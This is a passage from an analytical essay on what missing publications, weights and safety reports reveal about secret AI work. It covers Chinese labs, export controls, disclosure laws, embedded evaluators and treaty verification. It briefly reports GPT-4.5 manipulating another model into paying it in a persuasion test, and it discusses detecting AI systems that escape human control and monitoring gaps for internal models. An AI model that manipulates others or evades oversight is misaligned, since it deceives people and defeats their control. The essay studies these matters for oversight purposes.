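The October results are better evidence of the distance between the labs than anything either company had left unpublished. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the same hypothesis within a short time of each other, using unreleased models. This would have been an odd coincidence if one of them had been years ahead, though a single problem can't rule out a lead in some other area.

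### What would an unannounced capability look like?

A lab doing secret capability work would probably look much like OpenAI did in the autumn of 2022. The company's public product was a generation behind, its executives were vague about the next model, and forum users were debating whether it was stuck. Months later, partners were using the new model under another name. The signs can also be unimpressive. Sources described the beginnings of o1 as a model that could do grade-school mathematics.

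A lab is less likely to announce a capability if demonstrating it would be dangerous, or if the lab can gain more by using it than by publicizing it. Mathematical ability is unusually easy to announce because anyone with the training can check a proof and few proofs help criminals. By contrast, a lab with a model that was extremely good at improving other AI models could use it immediately, and would have little to publish except the improvements, which it would want to keep to itself.

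Outsiders would have trouble recognising such a model even from figures about its use. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every human workday. This measures how much the agents worked, not how well. If OpenAI replaced them with agents that were twice as good, the figure might stay the same, or even fall if the new agents finished sooner. OpenAI's models would then improve faster, but a customer could just as well attribute that to more chips, better data or a human researcher's good idea.

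## Which silences in AI could still be informative?

Leading American labs disclose so little about training their models that readers can learn little from one more missing paper. Silence is more informative where readers still have reason to expect publication, as with the weights of leading Chinese models, papers by university researchers, and safety test results that companies routinely report or are legally required to report.

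### Chinese labs and their weights

The Chinese startup Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded its full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). When a company announces a release date, outsiders can notice within days if the release doesn't happen.

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that developers seldom share training data and code, so this baseline does not extend to them. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed, so outsiders would learn nothing new if it withheld the next one.

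If a Chinese lab that had always released its weights suddenly stopped, that would be some evidence that it thought it had caught up with American labs. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China was two years behind because it had only five per cent of America's computing power. An engineer at Zhipu, another Chinese lab, told them that publishing weights does little harm to China's security, because only the United States has enough computing power to use the models in a threatening way, and it already has stronger ones. That argument would fail for a Chinese model that overtook the American ones.

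But a company may withhold model weights simply because it wants more revenue. Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release weights in full and managers who cared more about selling access to the models.

If several labs closed their best models at the same time, a government order would seem more likely. Suppose each of five labs has a 10 per cent chance of closing its best model in a given year for commercial reasons. If they decided independently, the chance of all five doing so in the same year would be one in 100,000. But labs watch one another. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, and its leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek released R1 and became famous. One successful closed model could similarly lead other labs to close theirs, without any order from Beijing.

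AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) relays a Reuters report from July that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. But according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a conference in Shanghai that month, the leaders of Chinese labs reported no government pressure to close their models. Both reports could be true if the officials were only asking for opinions.

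Some Chinese scholars want tiered rules for releasing technology. At a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that companies register basic open-source technology, submit frontier technology to a security assessment, and in principle keep anything central to national security closed. If China adopted this, unreleased weights would become more informative, because they might mean that officials had judged a model too sensitive to release. They might also mean that the assessment was slow.

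### What the proposed export controls could change

On 16 October 2026 China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. It would also ban exports of AI tools that generate malicious code. Exporters would need a licence for a second, restricted group, but the commerce ministry said most AI technologies would remain freely exportable.

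Rong Zhihui (2026), in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, lists the thresholds for large models. A model's core technology would be restricted if training took at least 10^26 operations, if the model had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten.

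Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Rong therefore expects the rules to have no real effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 or the open version of Qwen3.8-Max, while ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, would not be exempt.

This exemption gives companies a reason to publish before the final rules are issued. If several did so, a burst of releases might be followed by a quiet period, which an observer could mistake for new secrecy.

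Once the rules are in force, companies may have a reason to keep their weights private. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a company might need a licence to publish the weights of a new restricted model. AsiaOne reports that the company would not need one to sell foreigners access to the same model through a website or app. A company that already preferred to sell access could therefore avoid the paperwork by not publishing the weights.

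Alibaba's launch of Qwen4-Max without weights in November may be an early example of an informative silence. Alibaba had already kept several of its largest models closed, but if Qwen3.8-Max had an open version, the launch was a step away from openness. It came a month after the draft controls, so Alibaba may have been responding to them. The managers' wish for revenue would explain the decision equally well, and Alibaba may still release the weights.

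Labs might also stop reporting particular numbers. Researchers commonly estimate the operations used in training with this formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

Tokens are the short pieces a model divides text into, and active parameters are those it uses to process each token. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly one thirtieth of the Chinese threshold. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but not the tokens it learned from. If a lab that had always reported its token count left it out for a very large model, it might be trying to hide that it had crossed the threshold. It might also be protecting its training methods from rivals, so the omission would only be a reason to look for other evidence of how much computing the lab used.

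### Researchers who cannot travel

A Chinese researcher's absence from conferences abroad is now weak evidence about their work. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private AI firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before travelling overseas (carried by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent*, 2026). In September, according to the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (2026), Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some executives also needed approval, even for short trips.

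Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources both times, and it's unclear how many people the restrictions cover. Public rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, took effect on 15 September. They allow the government to stop citizens who violate technology export regulations from leaving the country, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). These rules apply to people accused of breaking the law, whereas Bloomberg described approvals that officials require because of a person's importance.

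When a researcher misses a conference abroad, an observer should check whether the researcher is still publishing, since a co-author can present a joint paper. If the papers continue, travel limits are enough to explain the absence. Officials deciding who may travel reportedly consider a person's importance to the country, not just seniority or employer, so a list of absentees might indicate whom the government considers important. The list would also include people who were ill, busy or unable to get a visa.

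### Authors who stop publishing

Following individual AI researchers would be fairly easy. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number who matter to frontier development, and many of them have published under their own names. But nobody seems to have published a search for secret AI projects based on authors who disappeared from the literature, as Wells did for Soviet beam physicists.

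Economists have also used publication records to study AI researchers' moves between universities and companies. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), by Roman Jurowetzki, Daniel Hain and colleagues, found a growing net flow into industry, particularly from elite universities to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Deep learning specialists and more highly cited researchers were more likely to leave for industry. Researchers' citations rose after they moved, but the gain faded.

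The study relied on the affiliations listed on papers, so it could not identify researchers who joined a company and never published again, who are the people an intelligence analyst would most want to find.

Jobs in industry are common enough to explain most of these disappearances. Nur Ahmed and two colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Many of their employers publish little or nothing. Suppose 1,000 of the researchers an analyst follows join companies in one year, and half of them stop publishing. If a secret government program recruits another 50, who all stop publishing too, only 9 per cent of the 550 silent researchers will be in the program.

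The analyst could remove most of the 500 by looking up their new employers. This would help find a government laboratory, but not a secret project inside a company, because the project's staff would have the same employer as everyone else there. Leaving Stanford for OpenAI is an ordinary career move for a computer scientist, so it wouldn't stand out the way a physicist's departure from Columbia for an unnamed wartime job did.

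University groups still have a stronger baseline because their students need publications and theses to start careers. If a whole group stopped publishing while its members stayed at the university, new jobs could not explain the silence. The group might have accepted secret government work, signed a restrictive contract with a company or lost its funding. Theses might help distinguish these cases. A group that had lost its funding would probably take fewer students, while one with secret work might keep its students, who might delay their theses as Herbert Anderson did at Columbia in 1940.

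Author tracking will also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any international agreement takes effect. A lab could then expand a secret project by running more copies of a model, without hiring researchers who would stop publishing.

### Tests that disappear from safety reports

System cards provide another baseline, since readers can compare each new one with the last. Persuasion tests, for example, disappeared from OpenAI's reports. In December 2023 the company had named persuasion as one of four dangers it would track in its most capable models, alongside cyberattacks, unconventional weapons and a model's ability to act on its own. Its system card for GPT-4.5, in February 2025, rated the model's persuasion risk as medium. In one test, GPT-4.5 manipulated another model into giving it money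 in 57 per cent of attempts.

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list. It said it would deal with the danger in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. The next day it launched two new models, o3 and o4-mini, with a system card that covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Readers could no longer tell from OpenAI's reports whether its new models were more persuasive than GPT-4.5.

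Publishing a persuasion score would have told competitors little about how OpenAI built its models, so commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for leaving it out. Under the old rules, OpenAI could not have released a model that remained at high risk after safeguards, which gave it a reason to take persuasion off the list. But it announced and explained the change. A lab that quietly dropped one test after a bad result would deserve more suspicion. Outsiders could also test persuasion once the models were on sale, which they cannot do with a model kept inside the company.

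Labs also drop tests for ordinary reasons. A test no longer distinguishes between models when they all answer nearly every question correctly. The lab may also have found errors in the test or replaced it with a harder one. An observer can check for these explanations by looking at earlier scores. A lab has more reason to retire a test on which models had been scoring 98 per cent than one on which scores had been rising from 30 to 60 per cent.

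Companies sometimes release a model without any safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. It described the release as experimental and published a card about three weeks later, after criticism. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and said the model was not a frontier model, a classification OpenAI made itself. No evidence has emerged that either company was hiding a dangerous result.

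### What the law now requires

Governments have since begun to require some reports. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's amended RAISE Act is closely similar. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties, and companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

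| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published July 2025; the Commission has had powers to enforce the AI Act's duties on these models since August 2026 |
| What the public sees | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
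| What only officials see | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Full frameworks and model reports, and serious incidents |
| Models used only inside the company | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Much the same | Mostly outside the AI Act |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its report by the time it makes a new model available. For a model above the threshold, a three-week delay like Google's would now break the law. The developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, but it can largely choose which tests to run. It could still remove a danger from its framework, as OpenAI did with persuasion, if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may also redact trade secrets and security information, but must describe the kind of information it removed and why.

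A legal duty to report incidents makes silence easier to interpret. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a lab has had a serious incident during the year. If labs voluntarily disclose one incident in five, a year of silence lowers that probability only to 8.2 per cent. If the duty leads them to disclose nine in ten, silence lowers it to 1.1 per cent. A lab that stays silent under such a duty either had nothing to report, failed to notice the incident, or broke the law.

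Under SB 53, however, only state officials can draw this conclusion. Companies send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts these documents from public records requests. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised incident totals, so an outsider might learn that there were four incidents but not which labs had them. Journalists could still notice if a framework or model report were missing, because companies must publish these on their websites.

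The law requires even less disclosure about the secret capability work discussed in the previous section. SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when the company makes it available to others, so a model kept inside the company needs no public report. The confidential summaries cover catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. An internal model could make a company's research much faster without appearing in those summaries, unless the company thought the speedup contributed to such a risk.

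The EU's AI Act generally doesn't cover a model used only for internal work, unless the company needs it to provide a product or service to others or the model affects people's rights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Act's code of practice, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Since Meta never promised to follow the code, the lack of a report in the code's format shows only that Meta chose another way to comply or has not complied.

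### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators could cover part of what these laws leave out. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

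OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An evaluator with this kind of access might see an unreleased model that the company has no duty to describe in public. If METR reported on Anthropic at regular intervals, a missed report would be worth investigating. It could mean that the two had fallen out, that a finding was too sensitive to publish quickly, or that six people had too much work. At OpenAI, an evaluator might say nothing about a project because it was harmless or outside the agreed scope. A published list of what each group could examine would help readers tell which reason applied.

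Both companies granted this access voluntarily and could presumably end it, though outsiders would notice because the evaluators could say they had left. The arrangement is weaker than legally required inspection. Scher points out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, whether or not the operators wanted them.

### Publications in plans to verify an AI agreement

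Several researchers have worked out how governments could check an international agreement to limit AI, and they give publications only a small role. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 measures for enforcing a ban on certain AI research. He includes monitoring public research only as part of one of them, intelligence gathering to find unknown projects, and suggests that it might catch people who break the rules openly, for example because they object to them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already studies scientific literature in this way when it checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

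Under a ban on frontier AI work, a published paper would be evidence of a violation, but silence would be expected from anyone who complied. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce such work to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Thousands of researchers would stop publishing because they had obeyed, and those who had joined a secret project would stop at the same time. Silence would be about equally likely in both groups (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it would be as uninformative as a missing fission paper in wartime Britain.

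Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists for *Signals in the Noise*, a report on the related problem of detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. They concluded that open-source intelligence is "complementary, not primary", because the most useful records, such as logs of what a model did, are private. The 12 kinds of evidence in their summary include conversations that users post online, network traffic, purchasing records and changes to public code, but not research papers.

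Large-scale computing is easier to observe than a missing paper. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They do so largely by spotting cooling equipment. Smaller data centres are much harder to detect. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings.

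Small experiments can escape this kind of monitoring. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No satellite could find a cluster that small. A missing paper would also be weak evidence of such work, even though publications would once have revealed it, because a single researcher with eight chips leaves almost no baseline from which to measure a gap. The project would become easier to detect if the researcher tried to apply the method to a large model, which takes far more computing power. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so small tests can't show whether the method would work there.

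Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering to be the most effective methods for detecting covert projects. An employee who knows about a secret project can say where it is and what it does, which can't be learned from a gap in the literature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs and interviews with AI staff as highly feasible within a year. Whistleblowers would need protection from their own governments, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also considers. Scher suggests asylum for their families and rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects.

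Two of Scher's other measures would create a new baseline. Organizations doing permitted but sensitive research would register their plans in advance and submit their results for review before publication. He proposes registration mainly to prevent accidental violations, but inspectors could also use it to identify experiments whose results were never submitted. They would then know which lab to ask about which experiment. The experiment might have failed, or the lab might have lost interest, and inspectors could ask for the lab's records to find out. Medical researchers already compare clinical trial registries with the published literature to find trials whose results never appeared.
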